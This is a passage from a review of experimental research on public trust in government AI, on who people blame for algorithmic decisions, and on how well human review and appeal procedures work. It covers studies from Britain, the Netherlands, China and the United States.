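| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
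| AI with benefits, plus poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, though trust stayed below the middle of the scale. Reading about them also increased people's sense that they had lost control, so people can think a government is more capable and still feel they have less influence over it. Adding a paragraph about a problem lowered trust by about a whole point compared with the benefits alone, leaving it half a point below its level for human officials.

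After reading the human version, 45.4% of participants wanted government to use more AI. After the benefits version, 23% did, perhaps because many thought the imaginary agency already used enough. After reading about one of the problems, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted government to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues describe these effects as robust across all three services, but the results for welfare are weaker. Only poor assessability lowered trust there by a statistically significant amount, 0.40. The falls for dependency and contestability, 0.24 and 0.20, were not significant. Only about 240 people read each version of a given service, so the results for individual services are imprecise. The welfare text also described human officials as taking four to six weeks over a standard application and causing hardship to people in urgent need. Trust was lower in this human version than in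 the other two, which left less room for a bad AI system to reduce it.

### The missing human comparison

The human officials in these vignettes have faults too. Tax officials make careless mistakes, welfare officials overlook documents, and tired or biased judges treat similar defendants differently. But no vignette describes officials who refuse to explain their decisions or whose decisions are almost impossible to challenge. The experiment compares people with ordinary failings to AI systems that nobody can properly question or correct, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of those more serious faults. A tax office whose human staff kept their criteria secret might lose just as much trust.

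The rise in trust has a similar weakness, because the second version describes only advantages while the human versions mostly describe drawbacks. Participants may have welcomed faster tax refunds without caring who or what processed them.

A better experiment would describe human and AI decisions, each with and without a workable appeal. Suppose removing the appeal lowered trust by one point for human officials and by 1.5 points for AI. One point of the drop for AI would then be the general effect of having no appeal, and only the remaining half point would be specific to AI.

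The three problems also overlap. The contestability text about tax describes a difficult appeal, but also staff cuts and officials who approve decisions without reading them, and it calls the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The three texts had nearly equal effects, so participants may have reacted to bad news in general. In a pre-test with 301 other people, those who read the contestability version were less confident that they could challenge unfair treatment by the state. This indicates that they understood the specific problem, but not that the problem lowered trust more than the alarming tone did.

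The experiment is good evidence that a government cannot rely on efficiency to keep people's trust once they hear about problems like these. It is much weaker evidence for the "failure by success" forecast, because participants read about the later problems without living through the years of success that supposedly cause them.

### Claimants and everyone else

Most people in a representative sample of the population are not claiming benefits. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants in three experiments with 3,249 people in total.

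The first experiment had 987 American participants, who were representative in age, sex and ethnicity. A fifth of them were claimants. They considered 36 imaginary AI programs, each of which was one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more applications. For each program, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

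In the second experiment, 1,462 British people, about half of them on Universal Credit, judged 20 programs against a four-week wait. In the third, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs with no human alternative. In all three experiments, some participants answered for themselves and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

On average, the Americans in the first experiment accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, while the British accepted 5. The American wait was eight weeks and the British wait was four, so over the whole wait the two rates are nearly equal, at about 19 points and 20 points. The third experiment's rate, 0.2 points for each 1% of time saved, also comes to 20. Participants apparently judged the time saved as a proportion of the wait, so an agency should not apply a result stated in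 weeks to a benefit with a different waiting time.

The error rates are harder to interpret. "5% more false rejections" could mean five more per 100 applications, or one more for every 20 that public servants already make. The researchers treat the figure as percentage points, but some participants may have read it as a relative increase.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the first experiment and 5.7 in the second. In the third experiment, when choosing between AI programs, claimants gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half as much. This doesn't support the explanation that claimants are more reluctant because they have more to lose from a mistake. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

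The British participants also said whether their trust in the government would rise or fall if it replaced some public servants with each program. The programs they least wanted to use were generally those they said would most reduce their trust, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others. Part of this correlation may reflect a wish to be consistent, because participants answered the two questions together. Telling some participants that a claimant could appeal to a person did not significantly change which programs they preferred.

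### Why a population average can mislead

Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first experiment and 4.2 in the second. The British participants had an incentive to guess accurately, since they earned an extra 3p for each answer within five points of the other group's average, up to 60p on top of a £1.60 fee. Non-claimants who had claimed another benefit in the past, knew a claimant or expected to become one did not guess measurably better.

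The researchers conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British results support this, since British claimants were wrong by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. But the American claimants in the first experiment underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, and those in the third misjudged how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. The evidence that non-claimants misjudge claimants is therefore stronger than the evidence that claimants judge non-claimants accurately.

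Suppose an agency asks a representative sample to rate a new AI program out of 100, where scores above 50 favor the AI over a public servant. Claimants make up 20% of the sample and give an average score of 46, while everyone else averages 52. The overall average is 50.8, so the agency reports that the public narrowly prefers the AI, even though the claimants, whose applications the program would decide, narrowly prefer a public servant.

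A gap of six points is small, but it matters when opinion is close or when an agency uses the average to decide how many wrongful rejections people will tolerate. Asking the majority to consider claimants' interests is a poor solution, because even well-meaning non-claimants tend to guess wrong. The agency should survey enough claimants to report their answers separately. The same caution applies to the welfare results of Wuttke and colleagues, who did not report claimants' answers separately.

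### Choosing an algorithm, then preferring the human's decision

People do not always resist AI, even in decisions about fairness. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants made a real choice with a little money at stake. They earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then paired them, and a third party decided whether to redistribute each pair's tokens.

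In an experiment by Chugunova and Luhan, participants could choose as decision-maker either an anonymous person instructed to be fair or an algorithm that followed the pattern of answers from a survey of 506 people. They chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. The researchers had expected people to want an algorithm mainly as protection against bias. To test this, they told some participants that the human decision-maker would know which of two paintings each participant preferred, a trivial detail that can lead people to favour their own group. Telling them this made no difference to their choice.

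When participants saw the results, though, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale, controlling for what each person had gained or lost. Ratings depended much more on whether a decision followed a recognisable principle, such as equal shares or rewarding effort. Decisions that followed none scored about 1.4 points lower, whoever made them. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and people 3%, so a more consistent algorithm would probably have earned better ratings.

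Participants may also have preferred the algorithm because it drew on the views of several hundred people rather than those of one stranger. An experiment that offered a panel of people as a third option could test this. 98% of the participants were students, who earned an average of €8.72, so the result is weak evidence of how claimants would choose when their rent depends on the decision. The result does suggest that an agency should ask people how fair a decision was after they receive it, as well as which kind of decision-maker they would prefer.

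### Workers with an algorithmic boss

People's experience of AI in one part of life might change what they think of its use in government. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in a field experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, which King's College London describes in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*.

Workers on an online marketplace for small jobs could apply for a task paying $3 instead of $1. Each then received a message from an algorithm or a named staff member, who had supposedly judged whether they were suitable for the $3 task. The researchers had actually assigned the pay at random and gave everyone the same work. Several days later, an apparently unconnected employer asked the workers whether they supported using algorithms for public decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

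An algorithmic boss made no detectable difference to the workers' answers, whether they got the better-paid task or were refused it. The workers had noticed the boss, however, because those with an algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort.

The task itself, in which some workers rated experts' comments about AI and others rated comments about fashion, did change some opinions. Workers who read mostly favourable comments about AI became 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read mostly unfavourable ones became 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

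The experiment measured support for a policy, not trust in an institution, and losing a $2 bonus differs greatly from losing a benefit. It therefore does not show that someone whose payments an AI system had wrongly stopped would keep her old opinion of AI in government. The contrast between experience and information still helps in interpreting vignettes, because a vignette is also information. Wuttke and colleagues may have measured something close to the effect of reading a critical newspaper article.

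### People who use a government chatbot

There is much less evidence on conversational systems, although many people now encounter AI in government through them. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) calls the effect of chatbots on trust in government a "critical research gap".

*When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025), a vignette experiment in Estonia, found that people were more inclined to use a government chatbot if they trusted technology and thought the chatbot useful. Trust in government and the chatbot's ability to explain itself had no relationship with intended use. But intended use is a poor measure of trust, because people may use a chatbot they don't particularly trust if the alternative is an hour on hold. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the British finding that an unexplained AI system lowers trust.

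The British government tested GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about public services, in two public pilots. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, and officials measured user trust as well as accuracy, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* reported that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, in an average of 10.7 seconds. Nearly 70% of users had found a 2023 prototype useful, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government added the chatbot to its official app in May, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

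The pilots' users had real questions about tax, benefits and visas, which is an advantage over vignette studies. But people who volunteer to try a chatbot probably like the idea already. To find out whether the chatbot changed their trust in government, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who had only the ordinary website.

An answer can also seem useful until the user discovers that it was wrong. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that the Open Data Institute put tens of thousands of questions about public services to leading language models. The institute found that the answers were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate, and that the models repeatedly failed to indicate when they lacked the information. Trust in a chatbot with those faults would be misplaced.

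None of these studies tests how people react to an agentic system. The British government has been testing an AI assistant developed with Anthropic. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in March that officials would evaluate it after the pilot ended (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*).

### Imagined and actual treatment by AI

Vignettes may exaggerate how much people dislike AI. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) gives three reasons, based on research about managers at work. People tend to overestimate how strongly a future event will affect them and for how long. People who have never had an AI manager have to rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. And when asked in a survey how they would feel once an AI was in charge, people may answer an easier question, whether they would like to switch to one now.

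In a survey of 488 British people, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Dong and colleagues then hired 504 online workers to take a personality test. They told each worker that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken it seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. About half of those who returned the next day received a deliberately wrong verdict. Workers who had taken the test seriously but lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, to about the same degree whether an algorithm or a researcher had judged them. Performance and motivation did not differ significantly either.

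The contrast with the survey suggests that experience may reduce people's dislike of algorithmic management, but the two groups came from different populations and considered different kinds of management. More than a quarter of the workers also never returned to give their verdict. The workers in Margalit and Raviv's study were less satisfied under an algorithm, so experience does not always remove the dislike.

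Vignettes can also understate how strongly people object to a wrongful refusal, because a participant with nothing at stake may find one easier to accept than a real claimant would. The difference between claimants and non-claimants suggests that this risk is real.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys, another 12.4% used survey experiments, and only about 8% concerned public administration.

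Vignettes are still the best method for some questions. A government cannot ethically take away some claimants' right to appeal just to see how they react, but a researcher can describe such a system to one group, describe a fairer one to another, and compare their answers. The direction of any change in trust is more reliable than its size, which depends on how vividly the researcher describes the fault and how bad the alternative sounds.

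A vignette also cannot show how long a change in trust will last or how people will act on it. Someone who rates her trust in the government at 2 out of 7 may still apply for a benefit because she needs the money. An agency could learn more by introducing an AI system in randomly chosen offices first and surveying claimants at all its offices before the change and a year later. It could also check its records to see whether people near the AI offices had become less likely to apply.

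## Experiments on whom people blame

A claimant may distrust an agency's software without blaming the officials who chose it. Many ethicists and legal scholars worry that officials can exploit this. They hypothesize that officials who let a machine decide, or who follow its advice, are blamed less when the decision turns out badly. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

### The machine as a scapegoat

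Officials were shifting blame long before AI. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites policy disputes within the European Union and between levels of government in the United States. A machine might be an especially good scapegoat because it has no obvious motive. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that discrimination by an algorithm angers people less because they see less prejudice behind it. People were also less likely to find a company legally liable if it had discriminated through an algorithm.

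The hypothesis also predicts more blame for officials who overrule the machine. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high computer-generated risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it as a justification.

In Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to make a lenient bail decision in marginal cases. Albright suggested that judges expected part of any blame to fall on the recommendation. But judges may also follow a recommendation because they think it is accurate, so the figure does not establish their motive.

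### Discrimination in the Netherlands, errors in China

In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) tested whether people hold a public service less responsible for discrimination by its algorithm than for discrimination by its human staff. In their preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated. With so many participants, this is good evidence against a large reduction in blame, though it cannot exclude a very small one.

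A Chinese experiment found the opposite. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame* (2025), Tao, Wan and Wen gave 1,098 citizens vignettes about administrative errors. Participants blamed government authorities less for an AI system's error than for a human one. They also blamed the authorities less when an AI system had only assisted with the decision. If that is right, an agency could keep its staff formally in charge and still escape some of the blame. Participants blamed the authorities more when told how deserving the victims were.

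Both experiments include a direct comparison with human failure, which the British experiment on trust lacked, so the conflict between their results is harder to dismiss.

### A judge who follows or overrules an algorithm

American researchers tested both parts of the hypothesis with a story about a fictional judge, which they gave to two samples of people, 923 and 1,842, chosen to resemble the US population. The judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge follows or overrules advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

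Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, one who had followed the algorithm received about 0.8 points more blame, and one who had overruled it received about 0.5 points more. Neither increase differed significantly from the effect of human advice. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

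These increases are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across the kinds of advice. A third sample of 1,423 people showed no significant effect of either following or overruling the algorithm. The evidence that an algorithm does not shield a judge from blame is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it adds to the blame.

In the third sample, blame also varied with participants' trust in experts, which the average hides. When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed it, they blamed the judge about 17% less, but this difference was not statistically significant. Surden's prediction may therefore hold for people who trust experts strongly, but they were a minority of the sample.

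Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment also assigned more blame. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this preference for personal judgment explained about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but the extra blame in that sample was too small to distinguish from chance.

All the vignettes concerned a wrongful release. The researchers could not include an unnecessary imprisonment, because nobody can know whether the prisoner would have offended if released. The results may not apply when an official wrongly stops someone's benefit, because the victim is then the person the official decided about.

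### Why a vendor may take more blame than a machine

The Dutch participants held the agency less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm than when the agency had developed it itself. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. The victim suffers the same discrimination in both cases, and an agency that buys a system still chooses it, agrees the contract and decides whether to test it.

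Other experiments suggest that people transfer blame between humans more readily than from a human to a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user's part in the harm but hardly affected their judgment of the AI system. The drop in the user's ratings was significant when the AI had moderate autonomy and smaller when it had little.

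Advice has a similar but much weaker effect. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how much responsibility shifted from a person who followed advice to the adviser. For selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 with a human adviser and 35.7 with an AI. For generous advice, the scores were 37.5 and 35.0. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI explained less than half of one percent of the variation in each case, so the difference would be of little practical use to an official trying to avoid blame.

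Managers may sense that it is hard to shift blame onto a machine. In an experiment on business forecasting, they preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, whom others could blame, unless they saw the algorithm as socially competent. A fluent chatbot might seem more socially competent than a forecasting formula.

Research on ordinary outsourcing gives the Dutch finding some support. A cross-cultural replication with 3,600 people found that politicians received less blame for a failed service if they had contracted it out to a private company, although the original English experiment had found no such effect. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, examined media coverage of two disputed EU policies from the financial and migration crises. Governments received a smaller share of the blame when they had delegated to an independent body than when they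 had delegated to one they controlled. An algorithm built in-house resembles the controlled body, and a purchased algorithm is closer to the independent body. But an agency can often specify what it buys, so whether an algorithm was developed outside is a poor measure of how much control the agency had.

### When the machine cannot be at fault

Courts cannot make an AI system pay damages, so a jury that blames one has to reassign the AI's share of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that share goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in imaginary cases, such as one where a cloned voice was used to fake a kidnapping and one where an AI system deleted business data. Each participant judged two of four cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI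 system itself.

About 36% of the participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants increased the share of the user, the victim or both. They could instead have moved the AI's whole share to the company, much as an employer is liable for an employee's fault.

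Some of these participants had merely scaled up everyone's share so that the total came to 100% again. After allowing for this, the researchers still found extra blame on the user or victim in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (They left out two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale.)

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If damages were $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000, even though nothing new had emerged about the victim's conduct. Under a stricter American rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

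Elish's moral crumple zone describes blame falling on a worker near the machine, and these results suggest that blame can also fall on the injured person. However, the sample was small, and none of the cases involved a public agency. A benefits claimant who followed a chatbot's bad advice might get more sympathy than a business that gave an AI system access to its files.

People may blame an AI more when it seems more human. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research in which participants read about real-world wrongs, such as racist labels on photographs. Some versions gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who thought the AI had a more human-like mind tended to blame it more and, when they had to divide the blame, to assign less to the company. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between blaming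 the AI and attributing human qualities to the AI systems people use every day. But they asked about AI systems in general, so giving a particular system a human name could still affect how much people blame it.

### Who should answer, and who would sue

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied who explained a decision and who received the explanation, with three options for each. Participants considered humans more legitimate recipients than AI systems. An agency that used one AI system to audit another might therefore need a person to receive the findings if it wanted the public to accept them. Because the experiment measured legitimacy, it does not show whom participants would have blamed for a mistake.

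A person who blames an institution may also take legal action. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) presented 5,000 Americans with two imaginary cases. In one, a well-qualified applicant did not get a job. In the other, a worker was wrongly refused unemployment benefit on suspicion of fraud. Each case had two versions, identical except for whether an algorithm or people made the decision.

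In the benefit case, 70% of participants thought the algorithm's process was unfair, compared with 41.5% for human officials. Reading about an algorithm in the job case first made some participants more critical. Among those whose first case had a human decision-maker, the difference was still large (65% compared with 40%).

Participants who thought the process unfair were at least as willing to challenge an algorithm as they were to challenge a person. The table shows what share said they would be likely to take each action if the same thing happened to them.

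| Case and decision-maker | Complain or appeal | Sue alone | Join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, algorithm | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0%* |
| Job, human | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7%* |
| Benefit, algorithm | 87.2%* | 43.4% | 61.1%* |
| Benefit, human | 79.8%* | 41.0% | 55.8%* |

\* Statistically significant difference between algorithm and human.

These percentages cover only participants who thought the process unfair, and far fewer thought so when officials had decided. Among all participants who read the benefit case, about 61% both called the process unfair and expected to complain or appeal when an algorithm had decided, compared with about 33% when officials had. The seven-point difference in the table therefore understates how many more challenges an algorithm might provoke. That difference is also less reliable, because the minority who objected to the human process may have been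 unusually ready to complain about anything.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments that bear most directly on whether officials escape blame differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Country | Harm | Who might be blamed | Result when AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Netherlands | Discrimination | Public organisation | No less responsibility |
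| Tao and colleagues | China | Administrative error | Government authorities | Less blame |
| The judge experiments | United States | Death after a release | Individual judge | No less blame |

Country could explain this pattern. Dutch participants may have learned from the childcare benefits affair to hold the state responsible for an algorithm. But the cross-cultural research on contracting out found that blame-shifting was typically weaker in East Asia, which would predict the opposite of the Chinese result. That research weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because it concerned politicians and contractors rather than algorithms.

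The type of harm may matter more. People might see an administrative error as an unintended technical fault, but expect an agency to prevent discrimination however it makes decisions. This would fit the Dutch and Chinese results, but not the finding that people are less likely to consider a company legally liable for discrimination when its algorithm caused it.

Whether people gain or lose from a decision also affects what they want from an AI system. In three experiments with 1,135 people in China, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* found that accountability mattered most to perceived legitimacy when AI decisions imposed losses. When the outcomes were good, people cared more about effectiveness. Results about wrongful refusals may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react if an AI system paid someone too much.

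Studies can appear to conflict because they ask about blame differently, even when participants hold the same opinions. Suppose a participant blames a judge 8 out of 10 and an algorithm 5 out of 10. If the participant rates each separately, the judge's 8 gives no sign that blame has shifted to the algorithm. If the participant has to divide 100% of the blame between them in the same proportions, the judge gets about 62%. This difference probably explains why the judge experiments found no trade-off, while people who had to distribute blame gave less of it to the company behind a human-like AI.

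People may also mean something different by "blame" when they blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) did not give participants a particular definition of the word. The fairness of a decision affected how much they blamed the humans involved, but not how they reacted to the AI system. Outrage, responsibility and legal liability are also separate judgments, so someone might feel less angry about an algorithm's discrimination and still think the agency should be liable for it.

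The Dutch and Chinese studies both concerned public bodies, so the difference between individuals and organisations cannot explain why their results conflict. That difference may help explain why the judge was not protected from blame. People expect a judge to think about each case personally, but they may accept that a large department relies on software. An experiment could test this by asking the same participants how much they blame the caseworker, the department and the minister for a single mistake.

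None of these explanations accounts for all the results, though the type of harm and the wording of the question seem the most promising. Researchers could separate the effects of country, harm and wording by using the same vignettes in both countries and varying whether the harm is an error or discrimination, whether a human or an AI makes the decision, and whether participants rate each party's blame separately or divide the blame among them. That would require 16 groups, and the Dutch and Chinese samples together would have provided about 220 people for each.

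### From blame to consequences

Blaming someone in a survey has no consequences for the participant or the person blamed. Even in the two samples where the judge received more blame for using an algorithm, the researchers found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge. Intentions to complain are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the RAND experiment, 87% of those who objected to the algorithm's benefit decision expected to complain or appeal, but in 2024 patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some patients presumably accepted their refusals as fair.

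An official faces consequences only if a body with the power to impose them acts, and that body needs evidence of what that official did. Australia's anti-corruption commission found corruption over Robodebt but referred nobody for prosecution. Public blame may pressure a government to order an inquiry or pay compensation, but the experiments did not measure either effect.

Officials might also use algorithms to avoid blame even if the public does not excuse them, because they may care more about what a manager, a disciplinary panel or a newspaper thinks. A judge in Kentucky who follows a risk score might misjudge how voters would react but correctly expect a disciplinary panel to find the decision reasonable. To test this, researchers would need to compare what happened to officials after similar failures with and without an algorithm, using records of dismissals, disciplinary cases and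 elections.

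## Evidence on human review and appeal procedures

The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is to have a person check them. European and British law give people a right to human intervention in some cases, and agencies that adopt AI routinely promise that staff will make the final decision. But a judge who expects a disciplinary panel to excuse him for following a risk score has little reason to question the score. Whether human review restores accountability also depends on when the check happens and what the reviewer can see and do.

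### Before the decision, on appeal, or by sampling

A caseworker can approve each decision before it takes effect, an official can reconsider decisions that people appeal, or an auditor can examine a sample of finished cases. Suppose software decides 10,000 claims and gets 300 wrong. If caseworkers check every claim beforehand and notice half the errors, they spare 150 people a wrong decision, but they have to read all 10,000 files. If the agency relies on appeals instead, and 12% of the 300 appeal and win, 36 people have their decisions corrected, some of them after months without money.

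Suppose an auditor examines 500 finished cases at random and finds 15 errors. Correcting them helps few people directly, but the auditor can estimate that about 3% of all the decisions are wrong, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Appeal statistics cannot provide that estimate because they leave out people who never appealed. An agency that replaces prior approval with sampling therefore gets a good measure of its errors but does not catch most of them.

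### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

Human review before a decision is issued cannot correct errors if the reviewer always agrees with the software. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Earlier research had documented this bias in aviation and healthcare, but not among public officials.

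Participants acted as members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. Parents and other volunteers sit on real Dutch boards, so ordinary citizens were suitable participants. Each teacher had a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The lowest-scoring teacher always had a good or mixed written assessment, while a colleague had a bad one, so anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher had followed the score against the written evidence.

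| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens showed no sign of automation bias. The two samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, but not a much smaller one. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits affair brought down the Dutch cabinet, and many mentioned it. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not statistically significant. The civil servants' caution may therefore fade as people forget the affair.

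In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the lowest-scoring teacher's surname, which was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, a common Moroccan name. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 792 of these participants, all citizens, dismissed the teacher 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

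The evidence for it is weak, because the difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from participants who had the consultants' advice, although that contrast could also be due to chance. Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0% compared with 8.3%).

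A reviewer who can overrule an algorithm can add a bias that the algorithm did not have. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky court records by Stevenson, which found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants.

About 91% of the participants in the Dutch experiments did not follow a score that they had good reason to doubt. But their task was easy, because they had only three teachers to compare and the contrary evidence was in the same table as the score. A benefits official on her fiftieth file of the day has to search for the payslip that contradicts the software. The experiments also gave participants only a number, whereas a language model can give the official a finished letter with persuasive reasons.

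### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that legally requiring a human reviewer can itself do harm. Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, the evidence suggests that they cannot. The policy then makes a faulty system look safe, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result, which puts that official in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

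Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This is much more demanding than adding a signature to a form, and it would delay harmless systems as well as dangerous ones.

The Dutch experiments count against the strongest version of Green's argument, because participants did overrule a supposedly accurate score. The higher error rate of Michigan's fully automated fraud findings also counts against it, but less strongly. Green's recommendation, however, doesn't depend on reviewers always failing. An agency can test a reviewer by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to her caseload, withholding them from claimants, and counting how many she catches. If she catches one in ten rather than nine in ten, the agency needs a different safeguard.

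Well-written reasons make legal errors harder to notice. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) examined 50 appeals over CalFresh, California's food assistance benefit. The study used a language model to translate the eligibility rules into formal logic, and another program to test whether the county's explanation in each case was consistent with those rules. The test found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to human readers.

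A violation in the explanation does not mean the decision was wrong, since a county can correctly refuse someone but cite the wrong rule. All 50 cases came from people who had appealed, so they cannot show how often explanations break the law. An official who asked only whether a letter made sense would have passed these explanations, so reviewers have to compare the letter with the law and the file. Software like this could help them if a lawyer had checked the model's translation of the rules.

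### Appeals that feel fair

Experiments on appeal procedures mostly measure how people feel about them, which may not reflect how many errors the procedures correct. Claimants might rate a procedure highly if a sympathetic official phoned each of them, listened carefully and then upheld every decision. They might give lower ratings to an office that recalculated their payments without contacting them, even though it would correct more errors.

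Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who did the review, whether the affected person could take part, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they judged human review with participation to be the fairest. The preferences for participation and speed conflict, since hearing from every claimant takes time.

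Human involvement mattered less in an experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They gave 267 people a scenario about a loan application. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender had informed the applicant, and a chance to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating, though a sample of this size could have missed a small effect. The earlier result may also differ because people were comparing a human reviewer directly with a machine, which probably makes the reviewer look more attractive. Oversight that applicants don't see may also make little impression on them.

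Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) found the most discouraging result. In an experiment on social media moderation, they compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None made people see the system as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more control over it. In their appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, the purpose of moderation and automation itself. An appeal about one deleted post cannot settle the broader objections, which may be why the appeals did not improve people's opinions of the system.

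Experience with real appeals has also given people reason to expect little from them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those 230 had trouble with the process. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that nobody replied.

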